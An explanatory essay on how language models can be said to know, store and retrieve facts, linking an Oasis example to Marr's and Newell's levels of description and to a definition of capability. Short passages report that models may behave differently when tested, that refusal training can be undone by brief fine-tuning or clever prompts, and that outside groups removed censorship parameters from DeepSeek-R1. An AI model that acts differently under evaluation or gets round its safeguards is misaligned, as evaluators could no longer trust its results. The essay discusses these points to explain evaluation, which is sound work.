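# What a language model knows and how it stores it: levels of description

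## What people mean when they say a language model knows something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such models. Because the writing is full of facts, the finished program can answer many questions about history, medicine or pop music without looking anything up. People describe this in the vocabulary of human memory, saying that a model knows a fact, has it stored, or failed to retrieve it. These are different claims about the program, and evidence for one may not support another.

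A small fact about a rock band is enough to show the differences. Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. According to Radio X's *Liam Gallagher* (2020), the band had been rehearsing in the basement for a while before it got a slot upstairs. Suppose somebody asks a model where Oasis played its first gig. Five sentences about the model are then open to dispute:

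- "The model can answer the question." This claim about capability is true if the model would reliably produce "the Boardwalk" under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given try.
- "The model knows the answer." On a demanding but common reading, this is true if the model gets the fact right however one asks for it, including from the club to the band.
- "The model represents the fact." This is true if the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular prompt, carry the information, the rest of the computation uses them as carrying it, and they could be wrong.
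- "The model has the fact stored." This is true if the weights, the numbers that training fixed, hold the information between prompts.
- "The model retrieves the fact." This is true if, during a prompt, the information gets from the weights into the activations and on to the output.

The first sentence can be true when the others are false, because a model can guess correctly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) describes how a model with no record of the gig could still infer the right club from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester music club that hosted early gigs by emerging bands. If that route works every time, the model can answer the question, even though nothing in its weights links the first gig to the Boardwalk. A model can also be right by luck. If it names the Boardwalk in only two of eight attempts,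 it can't reliably answer the question, but someone who saw only one of the correct attempts would think it could.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to answer an ordinary question about it. Calderon and colleagues give a model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. If the model supplies the answer, they count the fact as encoded, which is their word for stored. A model might correctly complete a passage about Oasis's first gig but get the question "Where did Oasis play their first show?" wrong. Or it might answer that question but fail when asked which famous band made its debut at the Boardwalk. Whether such a model knows the fact depends on how strictly we define knowing. Calderon and colleagues use a strict definition, under which the model must answer each of four questions, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time.

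A model's answers may not match what researchers can read from its activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes the B58, a bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 sampled answers. When the researchers instead asked the model to judge candidate answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be true. They then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. They had trained it on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it ranked "Volvo Buses" clearly first.

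Two details complicate this case. The samples did include "Volvo", which the researchers also marked as correct, and the probe could rank "Volvo Buses" only because they had supplied it as a candidate. Still, something in the activations separated the right answer from the wrong ones better than anything in the output did. On the definition above, the model represents the fact only if it uses that information, and this result doesn't show whether it does.

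A model can also store a fact without representing it at that moment, because the fact is irrelevant to the text it is processing. When a model is processing a bread recipe, its weights still contain the Oasis fact, if they ever did, but its activations most likely contain nothing about Oasis. These distinctions are not unique to language models. The cognitive scientists David Marr and Allen Newell built frameworks for separating descriptions of this sort long before such models existed.

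### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Board" has a probability of 0.6 after the question, and "walk" has 0.9 after "Board", then "Boardwalk" has 0.54. The software may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the same model can give the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists four distinctions that people tend to lose, including the one between the distribution a model computes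 and the single sample a reader sees.

The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, for bread recipes and Oasis alike. The activations are new each time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the machinery by following a single token through it. The model first turns the token into a list of numbers that reflects the token alone, without its neighbours, and adds information about its position. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream; every token position has its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step as a sum,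 which in words is:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The components in each layer only add to this stream, so researchers can examine what each one contributed to an answer. Much of the evidence about where facts are stored depends on this.

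Attention moves information between positions. In the question about the first gig, "Oasis" could mean a desert spring, but attention lets later positions combine it with "gig" to identify the band. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's list of values into a much longer one, suppresses the weak values, and reduces the result to the original length.

Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised picture of how an MLP layer could hold a fact. Suppose one number in the layer's stretched list is high only when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. A single large weight from that number to an "in San Francisco" feature would then be enough to store the bridge's location. They add that real models are messier, because a feature seldom corresponds to a single number and attention also helps recall facts. But the picture conveys what people mean when they call MLP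 layers a memory for facts. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP block with a set of alternative blocks, called a "mixture of experts".

Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, an automatic procedure adjusts them slightly so that the token that actually came next in the text gets a higher probability. Training on a sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk makes "Boardwalk" slightly more probable in that context, but nobody enters the fact as a record. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example answers to instructions or ratings from human judges. It changes the same weights that hold the facts, so it can affect what a model has stored as well as what it tends to say. Lin therefore warns against thinking of fine-tuning as a filter on top of an untouched core.

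A model can answer at once, or it can first write intermediate text when prompted or trained to do so. Researchers call this reasoning or thinking. The weights stay the same during this process, but the input grows, because each token the model writes becomes part of the sequence from which it computes the next. In the Oasis case, a few lines about the band's early days in Manchester might make "Boardwalk" the most probable answer.

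Reasoning before answering helps even with simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that it brought out correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable. The paper also found that a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to end on a wrong answer. A correct answer reached by reasoning is weaker evidence that the model had stored the fact, because it may have worked the answer out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test whether a fact is encoded.

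### Facts from outside the weights

If a user pastes a biography of Oasis into the prompt, a model can answer a question about the band's first gig even if its weights contain nothing on the subject. The same holds when an assistant runs a web search, because the search results become part of the prompt. The activations carry the fact for as long as the text stays in the prompt, and the weights don't change.

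Lin separates three places where a product built on a model may keep information. Parametric memory is what the weights hold. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of documents, logs and user profiles that other software keeps and inserts into the prompt when they seem relevant. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name is normally drawing on the last of these, and has learned nothing in the sense of new weights. (The company may later train on its logs, which is a different event and yields a different set of weights.)

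A system built around a language model can answer factual questions much more accurately than the model alone. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4's factual accuracy rose by 32.6 to 49.0 percent when the prompt included retrieved documents. The documents improved the system's answers but did not add to the facts stored in GPT-4. Researchers who want to study the weights therefore use closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or tools.

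### What depends on the differences

When a model names the wrong club, the right repair depends on whether the fact is stored in its weights. If the fact is missing, the developer needs a larger model or more training data that contains it. If the fact is stored but the model fails to recall it when asked, more data may waste money, and the developer needs to improve the model's access to the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that failures of access accounted for most of the errors that GPT-5.2 and the other strongest models they tested made on facts from Wikipedia.

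Access seems to be trainable. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models on two sets of closed-book questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. Such models do not need that instruction for mathematics, but the paper found that they do not reason their best by default when recalling facts. Further training with rewards for correct answers improved their reasoning for recall.

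A model can be marked wrong because a question is ambiguous. For their test, Calderon and colleagues considered asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Several films could have, so an answer other than the expected one would have revealed very little about the model's weights. Adding the director's name, Paola Cortellesi, left only one correct answer.

The stakes are higher when someone claims that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Suppose a developer asks a model how to make a dangerous pathogen easier to spread, receives refusals and vague replies, and reports that the model does not have the information. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. The model might have the information and still give similar replies because fine-tuning taught it to refuse, because the question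 was badly worded, or because it would only produce the fact with thinking switched on. Some models also behave differently in situations that resemble a test. Barez and colleagues suggest that studying a model's internals could help with claims of absence, though they concede that such analyses are often incomplete.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 illustrates why a refusal to answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the information. In the company's app, Lin reports, it refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gave the official line. Because the weights were public, outside groups could alter them. Some fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, but this proves little about what it had stored, since the new training could have supplied the facts. Others found and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The edited model answered politically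 sensitive questions and largely kept its scores on standard tests, which is much better evidence that the information was already in the weights.

Finding a fact inside a model does not show how dangerous that fact is. A fact that only a probe can detect is a smaller threat today than one a user can get by rephrasing the question. But Gekhman, Ben David and their co-authors on the Volvo study warn that undisclosed knowledge may surface unexpectedly. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also try to bring out such knowledge on purpose.

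## Levels of description in cognitive science and how they apply to language models

A level of description is a way of describing a system with its own vocabulary and without lower-level details. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure and leave out the molecules. A description of the molecules has to be consistent with the first one but does not replace it. Marr uses this example in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of a 1982 book on vision, to introduce his claim that understanding anything that processes information, including brains and computers, requires several kinds of explanation, each at its own level. The five claims about a language model and Oasis's first gig differ partly because they belong to different levels.

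### Marr's three levels

Marr's main example is a supermarket cash register. The top level of description, which he calls computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The cash register does addition, which turns a pair of numbers into a single number, such as 3 and 4 into 7. Addition has the same properties however people write the numbers. Order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it.

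The "why" comes from the shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer pays for them in one pile or two. A customer who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent nothing. Marr derives addition from these rules, which explains why the register adds prices and does not multiply them. (He calls it a theorem that the rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. Read purely as algebra, they also allow a register that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. It would charge about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item together.)

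The middle level, representation and algorithm, describes how the machine writes the numbers and what steps it takes to add them. To add 27 and 15 in decimal, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, which gives 42. In binary, it adds 11011 and 1111, again by carrying, to get 101010. Roman numerals have no columns to carry between, so adding XXVII and XV needs a different procedure. The representation also affects which properties are easy to see. One can tell at a glance whether a decimal number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true in binary.

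The bottom level is the physical realisation. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in the cash register. Marr also mentions that two engineers used Tinkertoys, a children's building set, to make a computer that plays perfect noughts and crosses.

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware and the task both influence the choice of algorithm, but neither determines it. Some facts therefore need to be explained at a particular level. The afterimage from a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye. A good explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations has to mention that two solid shapes fit the same drawing.

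Marr thought his colleagues neglected the top level. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He similarly complained that early artificial intelligence researchers treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. His example of a proper top-level theory was Noam Chomsky's grammar, which specifies how English sentences break down into parts but not how a speaker works this out. This roughly matches Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance.

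### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, noticed that his colleagues had a fairly exact idea of a representation but used "knowledge" loosely for whatever a representation has. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, proposed treating knowledge as a separate level of description.

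Engineers already described computers at several levels. A circuit handles voltages, a logic design handles bits, and a program handles symbols. Newell calls the program's level the symbol level and places the knowledge level directly above it. The system at the knowledge level is an agent with goals, knowledge, and a body that can perform actions. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects the agent's knowledge, goals, and actions. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell adds principles for more complicated cases. For example, if two actions lead to the goal, the agent selects both as candidates, and if it has two goals, it prefers an action that serves both.

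He then defines an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. Suppose a friend wants to win a pub quiz and knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. When the question comes up, we can expect the friend to write "the Boardwalk" without having a theory of the friend's brain.

The knowledge level leaves out how an agent stores what it knows, including the capacity, format and location of the storage. Newell places encoding only at the symbol level, and he prefers not to call an agent's body of knowledge a memory. He calls knowledge "a competence-like notion", meaning a potential for generating action.

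Newell also argues that no data structure could be the knowledge, and his example is a chess position. The position itself is finite and easy to store. But a good player can draw on an unlimited number of truths about it: whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and so on. The player works these out when they matter. What corresponds to knowledge at the symbol level is therefore a data structure together with the processes that draw conclusions from it. Newell puts this in a slogan:

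representation = knowledge + access

Accessing knowledge takes time and computation, so two systems can have the same knowledge but need different amounts of each to use it. On this account, a database row that reads "Oasis, first gig, Boardwalk" is knowledge only if some process can use the row to choose an answer.

The same reasoning gives a strict meaning to the claim that a program lacks some knowledge. Newell takes "it can't do this because it doesn't know that" to mean that no amount of work by the program's present processes on its present data would produce the action. If someone rearranges the program and it then succeeds, he suspects that the programmer added the knowledge. Outside groups fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers, and this training may likewise have added knowledge that the original model lacked.

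Newell concedes that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one. Taken literally, it implies that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is true of nobody. It is good at predicting that people can find their own bedroom, but bad at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. For the model described earlier, which can get from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis, a description in terms of knowledge alone predicts success on both questions. Explaining the failure requires a symbol-level description of how the model accesses what it knows.

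An agent's knowledge and goals do not always determine what it will do. Newell illustrates this with a short story by Frank Stockton, in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful woman whom the lover must marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals to him which door to open. She wants him to live, but she does not want her rival to have him, so the reader cannot work out from her knowledge and goals which door she chose. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because whole ranges of behaviour may have no explanation at that level.

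### Pylyshyn's semantic level and Dennett's intentional stance

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also proposed three levels, which *Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, compares with those of Marr and Newell. Pylyshyn's semantic level explains behaviour by the content of mental states, such as what a person believes and wants. The symbolic level deals with functional matters such as the size of a memory store, and the biological level with the brain. Pylyshyn separates them because each level's vocabulary captures regularities that the others miss. For example, people who believe that a band is playing at the Boardwalk tonight, and who want to hear it, tend to go there, whether they saw a poster or heard from a friend. This regularity would be very hard to state in terms of neurons.

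The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar way of describing things the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and predicts its behaviour on that basis. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to describe the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same role in both accounts.

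They differed over whether the levels are real. In the essays that Newell had read, Dennett treated a stance as something an observer adopts. Newell insisted that the levels of a computer "really exist, as much as anything exists". He points out that some abstractions fit everything: one can ignore the appearance of any object and consider only its mass. But an arbitrary electronic circuit has no description in terms of logic, and only circuits of a special kind do. Whether a system has a knowledge level is then a fact about the system, and an observer can be wrong about it. (Dennett later argued that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real too, which narrows the gap.)

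The early Dennett would accept that a language model "knows where Oasis first played" as long as that description predicts the model's answers well. Newell would also want good predictions, but he would expect some combination of structures and processes inside the model to explain why they are correct. His view therefore gives researchers more reason to look inside. Kersten and colleagues put Marr at the opposite end of the scale from Newell, because Marr's levels are mainly tools for organising an investigation.

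### Where the five claims fit

The top levels of these schemes describe different things. Marr's describes a task, while Newell's describes what a particular agent knows. The schemes are still easy to treat as one. *Marr's Three Levels*, for example, equates Marr's computational level, Pylyshyn's semantic level and the "content" level of psychology textbooks, before criticising the whole division as misleading.

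Developers could train two language models in the same way, except that one model's training text contains nothing about Oasis. Both models have the task of predicting the next token, for the same reason, so describing that task does not distinguish them. They differ at the knowledge level because only one knows about the band's first gig. Conversely, a tour guide and a quiz player can both know where Oasis first played but use that fact for different tasks.

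The table shows where the five claims from the opening section fall in each scheme. Dennett's "subpersonal" stance describes the parts and programs inside a system, and Newell equates it with his symbol level.

| Claim about the model | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can answer the question | Top level, but only the "what" | Evidence for knowledge | Behaviour that any level might explain | What the intentional stance predicts |
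| It knows the answer | No clear place | Knowledge level | Semantic level | Intentional stance |
| It represents the fact | Representation and algorithm | Symbol level | Semantic for the content, symbolic for the form | Subpersonal stance |
| It has the fact stored | Middle or bottom level | Symbol level | Symbolic level | Subpersonal stance |
| It retrieves the fact | Representation and algorithm | Symbol level, as access | Symbolic level | Subpersonal stance |

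The claim about capability does not fit any level of description well. It describes the output, which is part of what a top-level theory in Marr's sense specifies, but does not explain why the model computes that output. In Newell's scheme, an observer uses the capability to ascribe knowledge to the model.

Knowing has an obvious place in every scheme except Marr's. One could force it into his by counting the mapping from a question about the first gig to the answer "Boardwalk" as part of the function the model computes. That would again capture only the capability and miss what else people usually mean by knowledge, such as getting the fact right when asked about it from several directions.

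The concepts of storage and retrieval are hard to apply to language models because these schemes were developed around ordinary computers. A conventional program can keep facts in one place and search them with a separate procedure, but in a language model the same weights hold the information and carry out the processing. In the idealised example of the Golden Gate Bridge, the single large weight is the stored fact, and multiplying by it is a step in retrieving that fact. Newell's slogan fits this better than the image of a filing cabinet, because he never expected knowledge and access to be neatly separable at the symbol level.

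The word "representation" also has different meanings in different schemes. Newell uses it for any symbol system that encodes knowledge, including long-term memory, so a fact stored in the weights would count. The definition in the opening section covers only activations. A model processing a bread recipe may therefore represent the Oasis fact in Newell's sense but not in the opening section's sense.

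### From learning methods to trained models

Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels to machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), before chatbots became popular. They hoped that a shared framework would help colleagues who kept talking past each other. One of their cases is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal was to choose actions that earn the highest score. Its algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Hamrick and Mohamed placed the neural network at the level of implementation, along with other software choices.

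Critics said that DQN did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this could mean two things. The critic may object to the goal, which rewards points rather than an understanding of objects. Or the critic may think this type of network represents separate objects poorly. The first objection has nothing to do with deep learning, and a defender who mistakes it for the second will give an irrelevant answer.

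This analysis describes how people designed and trained DQN, not what the network learned. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this criticism in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* and argue that Marr's levels can be applied to a trained network only trivially until someone interprets it. Without interpretation, one can call the activations the representations and the sequence of calculations from input to output the algorithm. Both statements are true of every language model, whether it recalls the Boardwalk, works it out or names the wrong club.

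Davies and Khakzar divide the missing work into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. In semantic interpretation, researchers study what properties a network has learned to represent, using probes and other tools. In algorithmic interpretation, they study what operations the network performs on those representations, for example by looking for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a certain behaviour. Davies and Khakzar compare the move toward this work to the shift in psychology around 1960, when researchers began to study mental representations as well as stimulus and response.

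The argument is sound for claims about specific activations, but behaviour can also reveal something about the middle level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) matches each of Marr's levels with methods from cognitive science. Most of its methods for the middle level work without access to a model's weights.

A top-level description of a language model starts from its training objective, the one thing about the model that people specified exactly. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When decoding a simple cipher, it was right 51%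 of the time if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

A second top-level method compares a model with the rules of a formal system. In probability theory, for example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not should add up to 1. GPT-4's probability estimates systematically broke such rules, in a pattern that resembles human errors.

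For the middle level, Ku and colleagues borrow experiments that psychologists designed to study the mind without observing its inner workings. When researchers asked language models how similar two musical tones are, the ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do. Researchers can reconstruct a spiral arrangement of pitches from many such ratings. Another experiment looks for associations that a model does not state openly. GPT-4 replied cautiously and warned against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers, but when asked to pair words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben.

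These results limit what the model's internal organisation could be, but many different organisations would produce the same ratings. Learning more requires examining the model's internals, which Ku and colleagues count as work on the level of implementation. Some methods record which patterns of activation correlate with which information. Others intervene, as in patching, where researchers replace an activation with one from another run and see how the output changes. Ku and colleagues stress that correlation alone cannot show that a pattern helps produce the behaviour.

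The three sets of methods would yield different findings in the Oasis example. Given the training objective, one would expect a model to answer more accurately about a famous band's first gig than an obscure band's, because the famous answer appears in more text. Varying the question and studying the errors might suggest whether the model is recalling the club or inferring it. Patching could locate the activations the answer depends on.

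### Whether the levels can be kept apart

Ku and colleagues place patching at the implementation level, while Davies and Khakzar place the search for circuits, which relies on similar interventions, at the algorithmic level. On a stricter reading, both methods study algorithms, and the implementation is the hardware, since the same weights can run on different chips and give practically the same answers. Hamrick and Mohamed classify the network that processes images as an implementation detail when they discuss DQN, but as an algorithm when they discuss image processing by itself.

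Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a leaky abstraction for language models. Angelou writes that where to draw the line between levels is "a choice that needs to be argued for". Ku and colleagues partly agree, saying that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation.

How serious the leak is depends on what one takes a level to be. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, distinguish levels of analysis from levels of organisation. A cell and its molecules are at different levels of organisation because the molecules are parts of the cell. Marr's levels are different questions about the same mechanism, so one experiment can bear on two of them. If patching the activations at "Oasis" in a middle layer changes the answer, the result is evidence about both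 where the process happens and the order of its steps. It matters little which level the experiment is assigned to. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from that result alone that the model knows the fact.

In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015), the psychologist Bradley Love doubts that anyone can develop a good theory while staying at one level. At the computational level, a theorist can assume that people behave optimally and, when they do not, change the assumptions about their goals or surroundings until the behaviour looks optimal again, so the assumption of rationality is never tested. At the algorithmic level, many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people sort things into categories by comparing them with remembered examples or with an average, because both models fitted people's choices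 well.

Love also describes a perfect brain scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment. He argues that a teacher could not work out how to present a lesson from the recordings alone, because researchers would still need a theory of what the neurons are doing. People who study open-weight language models more or less have this scanner. They can record every activation, but the numbers that concern Oasis are not labeled.

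Love's remedy is to start at the middle level and use evidence from the levels above and below. In the dispute over categories, researchers compared changes in the internal states of both models with changes in brain activity, and the model based on remembered examples matched better. A similar approach could help with a language model that always answers "the Boardwalk", where we cannot tell from the output whether the model recalls the gig or infers the club. Love's criticism of top-level theories does not apply to the prediction about GPT-4 and likely answers, because that prediction followed from the training objective and the experiments could have refuted it.

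Love goes too far when he suggests that this sort of work may leave Marr's distinctions without a purpose, although he allows that they remind researchers what their evidence is about. Researchers who use activations to choose between two explanations of the same answer still have to distinguish the answer from the procedure that produces it. His examples are evidence against working on one level in isolation. The formal theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to state exactly when descriptions at two levels match.

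Bechtel and Shagrir defend all three levels by showing what each adds. In the part of the brain that controls eye movements, a network receives signals about the eye's velocity and integrates them to produce signals about its position. A map of the network's neurons could show how it integrates, but not why integration is the right operation. It is right because the eye's change in position is the integral of its velocity over time. The top level provides this explanation by connecting the mechanism to its surroundings.

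One argument for the middle level is that some patterns of organisation work in many materials. If two components each suppress the other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal is much weaker. Biologists found this pattern in networks of genes, but the explanation of how it works does not depend on what the components are made of. The bottom level still matters because some materials cannot support a given pattern.

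### Missing specifications and unclear goals

An engineer who builds a cash register specifies what it should compute, but nobody specified that a language model should give true answers to questions about Oasis. Developers specified only what training should reward, such as predicting text that contains mistakes as well as facts, or pleasing human judges. The objective determines only the direction in which training pushes the weights, and doesn't guarantee that the finished network computes the function that would score best.

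Marr faced a harder version of this problem, since brains have no designer. He inferred the task from the environment an animal has to live in. Bechtel and Shagrir think he was too optimistic about how easy this is, but the lack of a designer did not make the method useless. Researchers who study language models know the type of training objective and sometimes the training data, which is more than Marr had.

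Bechtel and Shagrir also distinguish the function that a system actually computes from the function that it should compute. Marr wanted to describe the first, even if in idealised form. Many later psychologists describe the second and assume that the system comes close to it. For a language model, the two can differ greatly. The function that the model actually computes maps a prompt to a set of probabilities, and if it gives the wrong club a probability of 0.7, that is part of the function. The answer is an error only by the standard of a second function, chosen by the researcher, that maps questions to true answers. This standard works well for testing factual knowledge, but it does not show what the model was trained to compute.

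Newell's scheme has a different weakness, because an observer must know an agent's goals to infer its knowledge from its behavior. This is manageable with people, since Newell takes their goals to be fairly stable and adults can often say what they are. A language model's goals are much less clear, and it may not have any. An observer could describe the same model as trying to continue a text plausibly, follow instructions, please its judges or stay in character, and each description leads to a different conclusion about what the model knows. Suppose a model replies that it has never heard of Oasis. If its goal is to tell the truth, it seems not to know about the band. But if a user has asked it to speak as a radio presenter from the 1950s, it could give the same reply while knowing the band's whole history.

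Newell doubted that one can speak of knowledge in a system to which one cannot attribute rationality. But he required only approximate rationality, and an experimenter can often make the approximation good enough by narrowing the model's possible goals. Asking a plain question and telling the model to answer it correctly rules out most other goals. The experimenter can then ascribe knowledge on the assumption that the model's behaviour serves the goal of answering correctly, and drop the assumption if the answers stop making sense.

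The assumption is fairly safe for the question about a rock band's first gig, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to hide the answer. It is much less safe for the question about the pathogen, because a knowledge-level description cannot distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that developers trained to refuse.

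## Capability: what a model can do, and what success and failure show

In Newell's account, an observer has to assume an agent's goal before inferring what the agent knows. Judging what a model can do requires a similar assumption, because a wrong answer the model gives while playing a character is no evidence that it couldn't give the right one.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin build this assumption into a definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", though it is hard to say what it could mean for a program to try. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way since the early twentieth century.

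### A definition of capability

An evaluator first has to specify the task and what counts as success. To test whether a model can correctly answer questions about where bands played their first gigs, the evaluator could ask about many bands and check each answer against a reference work. The evaluator also has to choose the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, how software splits it into tokens, and the rule for picking each next token. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture, though they admit that this boundary is largely a convention.

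One simple definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people in machine learning have something like this in mind. This definition accounts for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, but it is too generous. If every prompt gave the answer away, for example by ending with "Hint: it was the Boardwalk", almost any model would succeed by copying.

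Their own definition adds a condition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the questions:

if being directed at X best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at X

They use "trying" as shorthand for the first half of this sentence, and leave open whether models have intentions. In the behavioural test they propose for it, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, but not when the input changes in other ways. If a model asked for 23 + 34 is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

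Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. Repeating the number in the instruction explains this output better than adding does. Conversely, a model can try to add and fail. If it answers 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, it seems to be adding incorrectly.

To apply the same test to a model that names the Boardwalk, an evaluator could ask about another Manchester band that made its debut elsewhere. If the model says "the Boardwalk" for every Manchester band, its answers are better explained as naming a famous local club than as reporting first gigs. It can still reliably answer the one question about Oasis. Harding and Sharadin allow for narrow capabilities like this. For example, someone who has memorised every vase that an auction house handles can spot forgeries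 there without being able to spot them in general.

They set no fixed threshold for reliability. An evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model did not try, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about first gigs, refuses or changes the subject on 40, and names the right venue on 57 of the other 60. Its success rate is 95 percent. The same rate would mean much less if the model had tried on only 20 questions. The threshold depends on the stakes, since even one success at something harmful may be unacceptable. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as trying, because otherwise it would be easy to dismiss inconvenient failures as non-attempts.

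Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in every situation. It also works poorly for very specific capabilities, because almost any change to the input then changes the task. Deciding what a model's output is directed at may sometimes require looking inside the model.

### Success that depends on the conditions

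Suppose a model fails when asked directly where Oasis first played, but answers correctly when the prompt first shows three questions and answers about other bands. By this definition the model has the capability, because it only has to succeed under one suitable set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the intended task. They conclude that to compare two models fairly, we should give each the prompt that suits it best, even if the prompts differ.

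Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to carry them out. Harding and Sharadin point out that such training makes relatively small changes to the weights, and that a little further training or a cleverly worded prompt can often undo its effect. The model still has the capability, but it is harder to bring out. A content filter around the model can also block the capability, in which case the whole product lacks it even though the model has it.

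Refusal training can create a problem for the definition. Suppose it were so effective that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible repair, which is to require that the model has some practically available way of producing the result, where "available" means that there is a real probability of the model taking it.

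Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it changes the weights. Strictly speaking, it produces a new model, whose success is not the original's. Harding and Sharadin treat that success as indirect evidence that the original probably had the capability already, provided the fine-tuning took very little computation. This inference is reasonable for a broad skill such as writing code but unreliable for single facts, since a model can learn one sentence about Oasis with very little computation. A better test would be to fine-tune the model on the first gigs of other bands and then ask about Oasis, because that training could teach it the form of the answer but not the answer itself.

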